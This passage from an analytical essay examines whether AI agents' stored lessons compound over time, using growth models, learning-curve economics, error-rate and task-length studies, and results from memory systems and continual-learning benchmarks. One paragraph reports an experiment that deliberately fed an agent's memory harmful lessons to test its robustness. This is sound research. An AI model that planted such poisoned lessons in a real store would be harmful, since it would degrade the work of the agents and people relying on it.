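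When φ is exactly 1, the store doesn't plateau. It grows or shrinks by a constant percentage each day, a − δ, so a small rise in the loss rate δ can turn endless growth into a decline toward zero. If the store gains 4% a day and loses 2%, it doubles about every 35 days. If the environment starts to change faster and the loss rises to 5%, the store shrinks by 1% a day.

When φ is above 1, the model has a threshold instead of a plateau, at (δ/a)^(1/(φ − 1)). With φ = 2, a = 0.0002 and δ = 0.02, the threshold is 100 lessons. A store that starts with 90 lessons shrinks toward zero, while one that starts with 200 grows faster and faster and reaches infinity after about 35 days. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses an equation of the same form for the growth of capital, with an exponent above 1, and assumes that the growth coefficient exceeds the loss rate. This means that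 a stock that starts at 1 is already above the threshold.

No real store can become infinite, so the equation stops applying where it predicts an infinite one. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes how von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve with φ = 2 to two thousand years of world population in 1960. The curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, but the population remained finite after that date. An exponent that fits the past well can fall as soon as something else becomes scarce.

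Accelerating growth can remain finite. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth that follows dA/dt = f(A) reaches infinity in finite time only if the integral of 1/f(A) converges. If f(A) is A log A, the integral diverges, so A is finite at every date, although it grows faster than any exponential. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

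### The same equation in growth theory

Economists use a similar equation to model the growth of technology. One standard form is dA/dt = A^(1 − β) E^λ, where A is the level of technology and E is research effort. The exponent 1 − β corresponds to φ, and λ is below 1 when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole, so φ is −1.4 and each advance makes the next considerably harder. An important reason is that each idea can be found only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy improvement that AI researchers have already made.

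Growth can still be fast when φ is below 1, provided that research effort keeps growing. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022), the long-run growth rate equals the growth rate of research effort multiplied by the degree of increasing returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that even with φ at −1.4, a rapid rise in AI research effort could raise the level of technology about fifty-fold in a decade, an increase that would otherwise take more than 300 years.

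The same holds for a repository. Suppose φ is 0.5 and a company adds agents, so that a rises by 1% a day. The store will eventually grow by 2% a day, but that rate will fall toward zero once the company stops adding agents. A store that grows with the number of customers is therefore weak evidence that experience compounds.

The outcome is different when effort grows because the stock grows. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, full automation makes research effort proportional to the level of technology, which raises the total exponent to 1 − β + λ. Growth is then explosive if λ is greater than β. If better agents get longer and harder work, the exponent rises in the same way. Suppose φ is 0.5. If the improved agent attracts enough extra work to add 0.3 to the exponent, the plateau moves from 2,500 lessons to more than 300 million. If it adds 0.6, there is no plateau. Near φ = 1, a small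 error in estimating the exponent greatly changes the long-run forecast but has little effect on the forecast for the first few months.

For this reason, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a strict standard, counting growth as explosive only if the growth rate itself keeps rising at a sustained proportional rate. This excludes temporary speed-ups and growth that settles into a steady exponential. One could estimate φ for agents directly by giving copies of one agent different numbers of stored lessons, testing them on the same unfamiliar tasks, and counting the valid new lessons each copy produces. If φ = 0.5, a copy with 400 lessons should learn twice as fast as a copy with 100.

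### Why recurring work saturates

The number of lessons is only half of the matter, because lessons differ in how much they improve later work. Suppose an agent's job consists of 100 equally likely types of task, and one encounter with a type teaches the agent everything it can learn about it. After n tasks, the expected share of types it has met is

1 − 0.99^n

If an agent draws tasks at random from 100 equally likely types and learns each type the first time it meets it, it will know on average about 63% of the types after 100 tasks, 87% after 200 and 95% after 300. It learns about 63 types in the first hundred tasks, 23 in the second hundred and only 8 or 9 in the third. Meeting all 100 types takes about 519 tasks on average. The gains shrink instead of compounding, because each type the agent already knows makes it less likely to learn anything from the next task.

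In real work, some types of task are usually much more common than others. Suppose ten common types make up 90% of the job and ninety rare ones share the rest. After 100 tasks, the agent has met only about 20 of the types, but those cover 91% of its future work. After 1,000 tasks, the types it has met cover about 97%. Most of the gain therefore comes early. The agent keeps learning for a long time afterwards, but what it learns hardly affects its average performance. If the rare tasks matter more than the common ones, the average understates the value of this later learning.

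*Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) reports saturation in a system that stores written advice for solving spatial puzzles. When the system wrote new memories on every pass over the same problems, later passes often produced duplicates. By default, it now writes memories only on the first pass and uses later passes to update its record of how useful each memory has been.

*Speculate with Memory* (2026) found several of these curves. Its system predicts an agent's next action so that the work can start early, and it was compared with a version that has no memory. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, accuracy with memory rose quickly to about 40% and levelled off, while accuracy without memory stayed at around 16%. On a set of planning problems, accuracy with memory was still rising in the second half, from about 24% to 34%. On another group of benchmarks, memory gave a constant advantage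 of 3 to 5 percentage points with no strong upward trend, which is close to a one-off gain. These accuracies are cumulative and lag behind current performance, so a curve may still be rising after the agent has stopped improving. However, the comparison with the version without memory makes it unlikely that the gains are an artifact of averaging.

Gains level off because the list of task types is fixed. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1962 that repeating essentially the same problem brings "sharply diminishing returns" (quoted in Clement's *Is forgetting a problem?*, 2011). According to Geanakoplos's *Arrow’s ‘Learning by Doing’ and Complexity Economics*, Arrow concluded that people learn by solving new problems. An agent can keep improving if its work keeps changing or if its lessons apply to task types it has never met.

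### Fewer errors, much longer tasks

There is also an effect in the other direction. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, and any single error ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length H of task that the agent completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

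With an error rate of 1% per step, the agent completes a task of about 69 steps half the time. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles that length to about 138 steps, and halving it again raises it to about 277. The second halving improves accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, half as much as the first, but adds about twice as many steps. A note that prevents one common mistake might therefore barely change an agent's score on short tasks and still make much longer projects feasible.

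This makes experience more valuable, but the gains compound only if the longer tasks also teach the agent more and errors keep falling. If notes can't bring the error rate below 0.4% per step, perhaps because the model makes the remaining errors at random, the longest task the agent can complete half the time can't exceed about 173 steps, however large the store becomes.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each task takes a person. Ord found that a constant chance of failure (called the hazard in survival analysis) for each minute of human working time fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. A constant hazard gives each agent a half-life, the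 task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, for example from 50% to 25%.

In this model, an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its half-life. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. An agent with a half-life of an hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

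### Whether each step fails independently

The doubling from 69 to 138 steps assumes that one error doesn't make another more likely and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named a word at each turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best model in this test fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

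Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, and this still happened with larger models. At least on this task, models trained to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Other models did better when the researchers removed the earlier history from the context, so leaving information out can be as important for a harness as loading it.

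Later evidence on agents is mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) recorded 10,664 trajectories and compared several curves for each pairing of model and task type. Geometric decay, the curve that independent errors produce, fitted best in 28 of 36 pairings. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or a cliff, where strong models were nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed. Lowering the error rate on ordinary steps won't help much in those cases unless it also raises the critical length.

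METR's data depart from a constant hazard too. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. With a constant hazard, it would be about three times shorter. Gus Hamilton later fitted a Weibull curve, in which the hazard falls during a task if the exponent k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. He found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In 2026 Ord changed his mind, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail as they proceed.

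That conclusion may not follow, for a reason Ord gave in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes, and half are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and the hazard is constant within each task. The agent will complete about 49% of 60-minute tasks and 46% of 120-minute tasks. Nearly all the successes at both lengths are easy tasks, which makes the hazard appear to almost vanish after the first hour. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's type of curve can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precisely METR measures the curve.

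Zhao's solution is to run the same task repeatedly. With a constant hazard, two successes in a row on one task are as likely as one success on an equally difficult task of twice the length. If two successes in a row are more common than one success on the longer task, the hazard rises as a task goes on. In METR's older data, five leading models showed signs of a rising hazard, contrary to Ord's revised view. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao adds that the time a person needs may be a poor measure of difficulty, and that only experiments with one task at several lengths could settle the question.

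The disagreement affects how much longer tasks can get when errors fall. In the Weibull model, halving the hazard throughout a task multiplies its feasible length by 2^(1/k). If k is 0.7, which is within Hamilton's range, a feasible length of 69 steps rises to about 186. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the same METR data, which implies a k of about 1.6 in Zhao's model. With that value, 69 steps rise to only about 105. Fewer errors allow longer tasks in both cases, but the feasible length exactly doubles only if k is 1, an assumption the data haven't confirmed.

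### Learning curves in factories

Economists have studied learning from repeated work for much longer, mostly in factories. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright plotted the labour needed for an aeroplane against its place in the production sequence. The hours for the Nth airframe fell roughly as N^(−1/3), so the eighth took about half as many as the first, and the 64th about a quarter. Each halving requires eight times as much cumulative production, so the returns to experience diminish. Later studies fitted the same kind of curve to shipbuilding, machine tools, chemicals and semiconductors.

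A fall in the hours needed per aeroplane can still speed up later falls, because a workforce of constant size then builds aeroplanes faster and so gains experience faster. If hours fall as N^(−1/3), output per day rises as N^(1/3), and the stock equation applies with N in place of K and φ = 1/3. This is compounding by the definition used here, but it is mild, since cumulative output grows as time to the power 1.5, far more slowly than an exponential.

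Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* reports that Boeing's Seattle plant used 142,837 hours of direct labour per B-17 bomber airframe in September 1941 and 15,316 in August 1944. In a simple fit, the hours per airframe fell by 27.9% with every doubling of cumulative output. This corresponds to a φ of 0.47, which is higher than in Wright's case but still well below 1.

Combining Wright's curve with the half-life formula implies slower growth in task length than the doubling from 69 to 138 steps suggests. If an agent's error rate fell with experience as N^(−1/3), the length of task it could complete would rise as N^(1/3), so each doubling of length would take eight times as much experience. Task length would grow exponentially with experience only if each new lesson removed a fixed share of the remaining errors, and saturation makes that hard to sustain.

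It is also uncertain how much of these curves is due to learning. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Wright's explanations included more skilful workers, better tooling and the spreading of set-up time over more aeroplanes. Larger factories have the last two advantages without any learning. Mishina explains that learning and scale are hard to separate because cumulative output is the sum of past output, and both cumulative and current output usually rise while costs fall. Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, finds it similarly hard to separate learning from outside technical progress.

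### How fast organisations forget

A learning curve based on cumulative output assumes that a factory never loses knowledge, because cumulative output can never fall. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) concluded that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly. They estimated that an American yard building Liberty ships in the Second World War kept about 75% of its stock of knowledge from one month to the next, which leaves about 3% after a year. In a study of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner published in 2000, Lanier Benkard estimated a loss of about 4% a month, or 39% a year.

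In the stock model, these figures are estimates of δ. With a steady inflow of lessons and φ = 0, a factory that forgets 25% a month can accumulate at most four months' worth of experience, while one that forgets 4% a month can accumulate up to 25 months' worth.

Both estimates have met serious challenges. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) went back to the original records in the National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier estimates, possibly zero. For aircraft, Clement describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner for its manufacturer. Costs rose slightly around strikes at both McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed, then soon returned to normal. Once the economists allowed for strikes, parts shortages and other disruptions, forgetting played a much smaller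 role. Boeing's hours per B-17 also rose again, to 21,357 in December 1944, but by then the plant was cutting production and converting to another bomber, so the rise is not clear evidence of lost knowledge.

### What carries over to agents

Repeating the same task brings agents diminishing returns, much as Arrow described for people. Turnover is also more extreme for an agent than for a company. A frozen model starts every session afresh, so the agent is like a factory that replaces its whole workforce after each job and keeps only its manuals and tools. In the strikes that Kleiner and colleagues studied, the companies retained much of their knowledge because supervisors and managers stayed and took over the production line, whereas an agent has to rely on its repository. A new model that takes over an old repository is like a new worker with a predecessor's notes.

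But an agent's stored lessons go out of date because its environment drifts or a new model no longer needs them, not because they go unused. So neither 25% nor 4% a month is a guide to δ for an agent whose environment may stay the same for a year and then change overnight. Agents are also easier to study than shipyards, because researchers can erase an agent's memory and have it repeat the same task. This reset control separates the value of experience from that of a better model or better tools, which the factory data never allowed.

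The comparison fails most clearly on copying. Economists call ideas nonrival, which Jones defines as meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't diminish another's. Factories need time and training to pass on what they know, whereas a thousand agents can read the same note within seconds of it being written. This makes each lesson more valuable and reduces the effort needed for each discovery. But a thousand agents won't learn a thousand times as much as one, because they will often discover the same thing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 3/4, which implies that a thousand researchers working at once achieve about as much as 178 would without duplication. If a thousand agents share a job with 100 equally likely types of task and each does one task, they will almost certainly encounter all 100 types, and will then have nothing left to learn from that job.

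## Experiments by the builders of memory systems

Most measurements of what stored experience does for an agent come from the people who build memory systems. They typically run an agent through a benchmark with and without their system, then compare the average scores. This comparison can show that a store helps on a particular sequence of tasks, or stream. But it can't show whether the gain compounds, which requires a curve of performance against the number of tasks seen. Few of the experiments include one.

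### How the systems turn trajectories into lessons

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores short pieces of strategy. When a task arrives, the system finds the most similar past task by embedding and adds the lessons from it to the agent's instructions. When the agent finishes, its language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The model then writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The lessons explain why the approach worked or, if it failed, what to avoid. The system adds them to the store without merging or deleting anything.

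In one test, an agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase on a shopping site. Without memory, it looked only at the table of recent orders and gave the wrong date, but with a stored hint it opened the full order history and found the right one. On the shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from failures added. Giving it lessons from more past tasks lowered its success rate, which fell to 44.4% with four tasks instead of one.

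Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, tried to stop models from losing information when they rewrite their own notes. They studied Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which the model rewrites its whole memory at every step. After 60 steps the memory held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model compressed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved without any memory. This is an abrupt version of the summarization drift that Du describes.

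ACE keeps a playbook of separate entries, each with counts of how often it has helped or done harm. One model plays three roles: the Generator attempts the task and marks which entries helped or misled it, the Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and the Curator writes new entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so a single bad rewrite can't erase everything else. On one set of test tasks, ACE raised the average score from 53.3% to 70.3%, but only to 56.9% when the model had to rewrite the whole playbook each time. The published software may remove fewer entries than the design calls for. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that it only adds entries and doesn't prune them effectively, so its researchers capped the playbook at 100 entries.

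EvoLib, a Microsoft system described in *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026), refines its lessons the most. Its library holds skills, which may be functions from programs, solved sub-problems from mathematical proofs or sequences of actions, and insights, which are lessons about mistakes. EvoLib makes several attempts at each task, each with a different sample of entries from the library. It then scores the attempts itself and extracts new entries from the best one. If a new entry does much the same job as an old one, EvoLib merges the two into a more general entry.

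EvoLib also gives each entry a weight, and samples entries with higher weights more often. The main part of the weight is the entry's "Future Information Gain" on a task:

FutureIG = log(average score of attempts given the entry) − log(average score of the other attempts)

As a hypothetical example, if attempts that received an entry average 0.8 and the others average 0.5, the gain is log(1.6), or about 0.47. A useless entry gets 0 and a harmful one gets a negative number. EvoLib averages the result over every task on which it has tried the entry, so one mistaken score has little effect. Xu and colleagues interpret this number as how much an entry helps produce useful later entries, which compounding requires. However, the formula measures only task scores, which an entry can raise without leading to any new lesson.

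*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Hippocam, which repeatedly condenses the agent's own history rather than keeping a separate store. When the agent finishes a sub-goal, Hippocam replaces the record of the work with a note of the results and the evidence for them. Later it merges old notes into shorter summaries, gradually dropping details that the agent doesn't use. The original records remain beneath the summaries, arranged as a tree, and the agent can open a summary to recover the missing details.

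Other systems differ in where their lessons come from and what form they take. Contextual Experience Replay stores descriptions of how a website works alongside routines that succeeded there. Agent KB pools experience from agents built on different software. IBM's ALTK-Evolve draws lessons from trajectories, retrieves them by similarity, and uses a language model to resolve conflicts between them.

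### The gains they report

The table gives success rates or accuracy in percent, with and without each system.

| System | Benchmark | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | WebArena (using websites) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| ReasoningBank | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| ACE | AppWorld (operating everyday apps) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4 | 59.4 |
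| ACE | DDXPlus (medical diagnosis) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75.2 | 90.2 |
| EvoLib | HMMT (competition mathematics) | o4-mini | 57.0 | 77.4 |
| EvoLib | PDDL (planning) | o4-mini | 62.8 | 72.8 |
| Hippocam | ALFWorld (household tasks) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78.4 | 97.8 |
| Hippocam | StreamBench (first 150 tasks in each of two streams) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.0 | 81.7 |

AgentToolkit's *Altk Evolve* reports that ALTK-Evolve raised AppWorld scores by 8.9 points overall and by 14.2 points on the hardest tasks. The gain on the hardest tasks was 74% in relative terms, which implies that the score rose from about 19% to 33%. The relative gain is large mainly because the starting score was low.

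On FiNER, a test of labelling financial documents, ACE added 7.5 points for GPT-5.1 and only 2.4 for the weaker Llama 3.3 70B, even though stronger models may need stored lessons less. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences to the quality of the lessons, since a weaker model is worse at reflecting on its own work.

### How much of the gain is extra computing

A memory system often uses more computation than the agent it is compared with, and extra computation can raise scores by itself. This is a minor concern for ReasoningBank, which used only 4.3% more tokens per task than the agent without memory because its agent needed fewer steps. ACE more than doubled input tokens at test time, although most of them were repeated text that providers charge less to process.

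The issue is serious for EvoLib because EvoLib attempts each problem several times. Xu and colleagues therefore gave an agent without memory the same budget to make many independent attempts and choose the best. On the mathematics problems, this agent scored 74.2%, compared with 57.0% for a single attempt and 77.4% for EvoLib. The library accounts for about 3 of the 20 points that EvoLib gained. On BigCodeBench, a set of hard programming tasks, it accounts for about 4 of the 11 points gained. On a third benchmark, LiveCodeBench, a method that refines solutions to each problem separately scored the same as EvoLib.

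Experience from one problem did help with others, however. When Xu and colleagues gave each problem its own library, the agent did worse than with a shared library, especially at larger budgets. In the planning test, where the agent met each task only once, EvoLib also outperformed Dynamic Cheatsheet within the same budget, scoring 72.8% to its 65.0%.

Ouyang and colleagues extended ReasoningBank to use extra computing for learning. The agent attempts each task five times and compares the attempts to draw better lessons. They describe a positive feedback loop in which good memory leads to better attempts, and more attempts lead to better memory. On the shopping tasks, choosing the best of five attempts raised success from 39.0% to 42.2% without memory, and from 49.7% to 55.1% with it.

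More attempts improved the memory, but memory didn't make choosing among attempts more valuable. With memory, an attempt picked at random from the five succeeded 53.0% of the time, so better lessons account for 3.3 points of the improvement. Choosing the best attempt added only 2.1 points more, compared with 3.2 without memory. If the gains compounded, the advantage should widen as the stream goes on, but averages over the whole stream can't show whether it did.

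### When agents can't tell what worked

ACE's results depend heavily on feedback. On AppWorld, where the agent can see whether its code runs, learning without correct answers worked almost as well as learning with them (57.2% against 59.4%). On the financial documents, which gave no such signal, an agent with no experience scored 70.7%. Learning as it went raised the score to 76.7% when the agent saw the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% when it didn't, because its lessons were unreliable.

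Occasional errors do less harm. ReasoningBank's judge was right 72.7% of the time, and simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues also told ACE's Reflector to produce harmful lessons. When it did so at every fifth step, accuracy on the financial documents was 76.1%, compared with 70.7% without ACE. When it did so at every step, accuracy fell to 66.7%. A store can evidently still help when a moderate share of its lessons are bad, if the good ones outnumber them.

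### Performance against the number of tasks

Ouyang and colleagues plot cumulative success over WebArena's 182 website-administration tasks, and the agent with ReasoningBank does better than the one without. But a constant advantage could produce a higher curve as easily as a growing one could. EvoLib's curves rise faster than those of its rivals, but their horizontal axis is the amount of computing used, not experience. Microsoft's blog post *EvoLib* says that performance improves consistently as the library evolves, but its graphs use the same horizontal axis.

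ACE does not plot scores against the number of tasks completed, but Zhang and colleagues did vary the number of passes through the same training tasks. One pass raised the AppWorld average from 42.4% to 56.8%. Allowing up to five passes raised it to 59.4%, so the first pass produced 14.4 of the 17 points. More reflection on each attempt had a similar effect, with scores rising up to five rounds and falling at ten. Returns diminished in both cases, as one would expect from repeating the same work.

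Hippocam's experiment on StreamBench is the most informative. In one stream of tasks the agent makes medical diagnoses, and in the other it chooses among 50 software tools. After each answer, it sees the correct one. Zeng and colleagues plot cumulative accuracy over 300 tasks per stream for Hippocam and two rival memory systems, A-Mem and Letta. Cumulative accuracy lags behind current performance, so calculating accuracy separately for each half of a stream is clearer. The table also includes HiAgent, which summarises finished sub-goals and did no better than an agent without memory on the tool tasks.

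| Stream | System | Tasks 1–150 | Tasks 151–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Hippocam | 87.3% | 98.7% |
| Diagnosis | A-Mem | 84.0% | 98.7% |
| Diagnosis | Letta | 86.0% | 97.3% |
| Tool choice | Hippocam | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Tool choice | Letta | 76.7% | 78.0% |
| Tool choice | A-Mem | 74.0% | 74.7% |
| Tool choice | HiAgent | 61.3% | 61.3% |

On diagnosis, Hippocam and A-Mem each answered 148 of the last 150 questions correctly. Hippocam's final lead over A-Mem therefore comes entirely from the first half, as does half of its four-answer lead over Letta. All three systems scored close to the maximum in the second half. Part of the improvement may have come from easier cases later in the test. Zeng and colleagues can't rule this out because they stopped running the agent without memory at task 150.

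On tool choice, HiAgent scored the same in both halves, which suggests that they were about equally hard. Letta and A-Mem barely improved. Hippocam gave eight more correct answers in the second half than in the first, which could easily be chance in a single run of this length. The flattening matches the model of recurring work in the previous section. If each of the 50 tools were equally likely to be the right choice, about 95% of them would come up in the first 150 tasks, leaving little to learn in the next 150.

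Stored experience may also lower costs. Hippocam's cost per task fell by about 10% in the second half of both streams, even though the agent was reading a longer history. The provider charged much less for most of that history because it had already processed the text, so the saving depends on how providers set prices. Condensing the history accounted for about a third of the total cost on the tool stream.

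### Similar tasks and chosen rivals

Benchmarks tend to favour stored experience because their tasks resemble one another. In Zeng and colleagues' household tests, some tasks had the same goal and room layout as earlier ones and differed only in where the objects were. Even a simple store does well on such tasks. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* reports that keeping successful trajectories and showing them to the agent as examples raised success on ALFWorld from 73% to 89%. A builder who doesn't compare a system with this simple alternative can't tell how much its more elaborate processing contributes. When Zeng and colleagues replaced Hippocam's long-term summaries with an empty placeholder, success on the household tasks fell only from 100% to 94%.

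The order of the tasks matters too. *LifeMem* (2026) found that its memory system scored 44.1% with GPT-4o-mini when similar tasks came one after another, but 39.6% when the same tasks came in random order. Storing new trajectories in batches of five of the same kind recovered a little under half of the loss. EvoLib handled mixed tasks better, and its lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet on the planning tasks was largest, at 9 points, when the order was random. An agent in an office would usually get a mix of tasks, so results from sorted benchmarks probably overstate how much it would gain from memory.

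Builders also choose which competing systems to test and how to set them up. ReasoningBank gained 8.3 points on WebArena in its builders' tests. On Xu and colleagues' planning tasks it scored 62.8%, the same as without memory, and on Zeng and colleagues' StreamBench tasks it scored 68.3%, slightly below the 69.0% without memory. These results could all be correct. Ouyang and colleagues designed ReasoningBank for tasks with many steps, whereas each StreamBench task requires a single answer. Zeng and colleagues also let Hippocam use its normal tools on StreamBench, while the other systems had to answer through the benchmark's own interface, and they didn't equalise the computing each system used. Independent tests, covered in the next section, avoid some of these problems.

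### Whether old experience speeds up new learning

Gains could still compound if lessons from one kind of work helped an agent learn another kind faster. This requires lessons to transfer, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Ouyang and colleagues emphasise ReasoningBank's results on WebArena tasks that span several websites, where the success rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 10.3% to 13.8%. There were only 29 such tasks, so successes rose from three to four. On Mind2Web, another web benchmark, the same model chose the right action in 36.6% of steps in unfamiliar domains, up from 31.9%, but completed only 1.6% of whole tasks, up from 1.0%.

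In a more revealing test, Zeng and colleagues let agents gather experience on household tasks, then gave them simulated science experiments. Some agents started the science tasks with their household memory and others with an empty one. In a separate condition, agents had only their household memory and couldn't carry anything from one science task to the next. Together, the results show how the two kinds of experience interact. The scores are average progress on the science tasks.

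| Experience available | ACE | Hippocam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| Science tasks only | 52.5% | 55.9% |
| Household tasks only | 62.7% | 78.9% |
| Both | 66.5% | 75.1% |

Science experience alone raised ACE's score by 3.7 points, and household experience alone raised it by 13.9. Together they raised it by 17.7, almost exactly the sum. If household experience had helped ACE learn faster from the science tasks, the combined gain should have been larger. Hippocam gained much more than ACE from household experience, but it did slightly worse when it also accumulated science experience. Household experience lowered the scores of some other systems. ReasoningBank, for example, scored 48.6% when it began the science tasks with an empty memory and 37.4% when it began with its household memory.

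These are single runs, so small differences mean little, and the science stream may have been too short for faster learning to show. A second test, which moved from question answering to fact checking, gave a different pattern. ACE's accuracy was 59.3% with no experience, 57.9% with question-answering experience alone, 61.8% with fact-checking experience alone and 63.8% with both. The combined gain of 4.5 points is larger than the sum of the separate effects, about 1 point, which is what we would expect if the earlier experience had helped ACE learn faster. Hippocam's combined gain also exceeded the sum of its separate effects, by 3.5 points. But differences of this size could easily arise by chance in single runs, and they depend on the scoring. Hippocam scored 6 points higher on the fact-checking stream with its earlier experience than with an empty memory, but only 2 points higher when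 Zeng and colleagues extracted the answers differently.

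## Benchmarks that compare an agent with its memory-wiped self

Zeng and colleagues' StreamBench test had no reset control in its second half. Two benchmarks from 2026 include a reset control throughout. Continual Learning Bench uses realistic office and engineering work, and Continual-ARC uses abstract puzzles.

### Why an agent has to be its own control

An agent's score alone doesn't show whether it has learned. A strong model that retains nothing between tasks may still outscore a weaker one that improves steadily. Comparing an agent's scores on early and late tasks doesn't reliably show learning either, because the late tasks may be harder or easier.

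*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested models without memory on puzzles that kept returning in new versions. These models couldn't learn, yet they used 3 to 16 percentage points more of their budget on returning types of puzzle than on new ones, depending on the model. An agent whose budget use stayed level on that stream would therefore have learned something, although its curve would have looked flat. A reset control accounts for the model's ability and the difficulty of the puzzles.

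### Two formulas for the gain

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, define the gain on each problem as the agent's reward with its memory minus its reward without it. Because the six jobs in their benchmark use different scales, they divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (r_memory − r_wiped) / (r_max − r_wiped)

Here r_memory and r_wiped are the average rewards with and without memory, and r_max is the highest possible average reward. In the database job, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 with its history and 0.205 without it, out of a maximum of 1. Its normalized gain was therefore 0.346 / 0.795, or 43.6%.

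Continual-ARC charges agents for feedback, so a lower score is better. Let U be the average share of the feedback budget that an agent uses, and U₀ the share that its reset control uses. U* is the share that an agent with perfect memory would use if it paid what the reset control paid on meeting each type of puzzle for the first time, and nothing whenever that type returned. The "share learned" is

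L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)

Suppose the reset control uses 20% of its budget on average, and 25 of the 200 puzzles are first encounters that take about as much of the budget as the rest. An agent with perfect memory would use its budget only on those 25, so U* is 20% × 25/200, or 2.5%. An agent that used 13% would have achieved (20 − 13) / (20 − 2.5), or 40%, of the savings possible with perfect memory.

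Normalized gain compares an agent with a perfect score, which it may be unable to reach however much it remembers. The share learned compares it with perfect recall, so an agent can get the maximum score without generalizing. Lenton and colleagues therefore also test agents on types of puzzle the agents have never seen.

A gain needs to be read beside the absolute score, because both formulas can give a large gain to an agent that does badly without its memory. In one job, agents estimate how long patients with a fictional disease survive, and a score of zero means doing no better than a crude average. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the twelve systems on this job but also the lowest score. It totalled −0.78 with its notes, and its gain was large only because it totalled −1.58 without them. In Continual-ARC, the small model Qwen3.5-9B solved 31 of 100 unfamiliar puzzles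 in a plain loop but only 18 inside a harness, where it often failed to write a readable action. An agent with that problem can improve just by learning to operate the harness.

### Six jobs with something hidden to learn

Each job in Continual Learning Bench is a sequence of problems with a shared structure that an agent can discover only by working on them.

| Job | Problems | What the agent can discover |
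|---|---|---|
| Monitoring radio spectrum | 90 | Which 13 channels are in use, including those silent in the current scan |
| Fixing bugs | 19 | Where the important code is in two projects, and how to run their tests |
| Estimating survival from a disease | 20 | Causes shared by five studies that record them differently |
| Querying a database | 40 | What obscure column names mean, and which formats each table uses |
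| Playing poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three types of opponent |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates and price effects that hold across three stores |

Asawa and colleagues built the jobs around facts that no model could have learned in training. In the database, for instance, they abbreviated the column names and stored electronics prices in cents but other prices in dollars. Two or three experts in each field then judged whether the work was realistic, whether early problems taught something useful for later ones, and whether an agent's performance should measurably improve.

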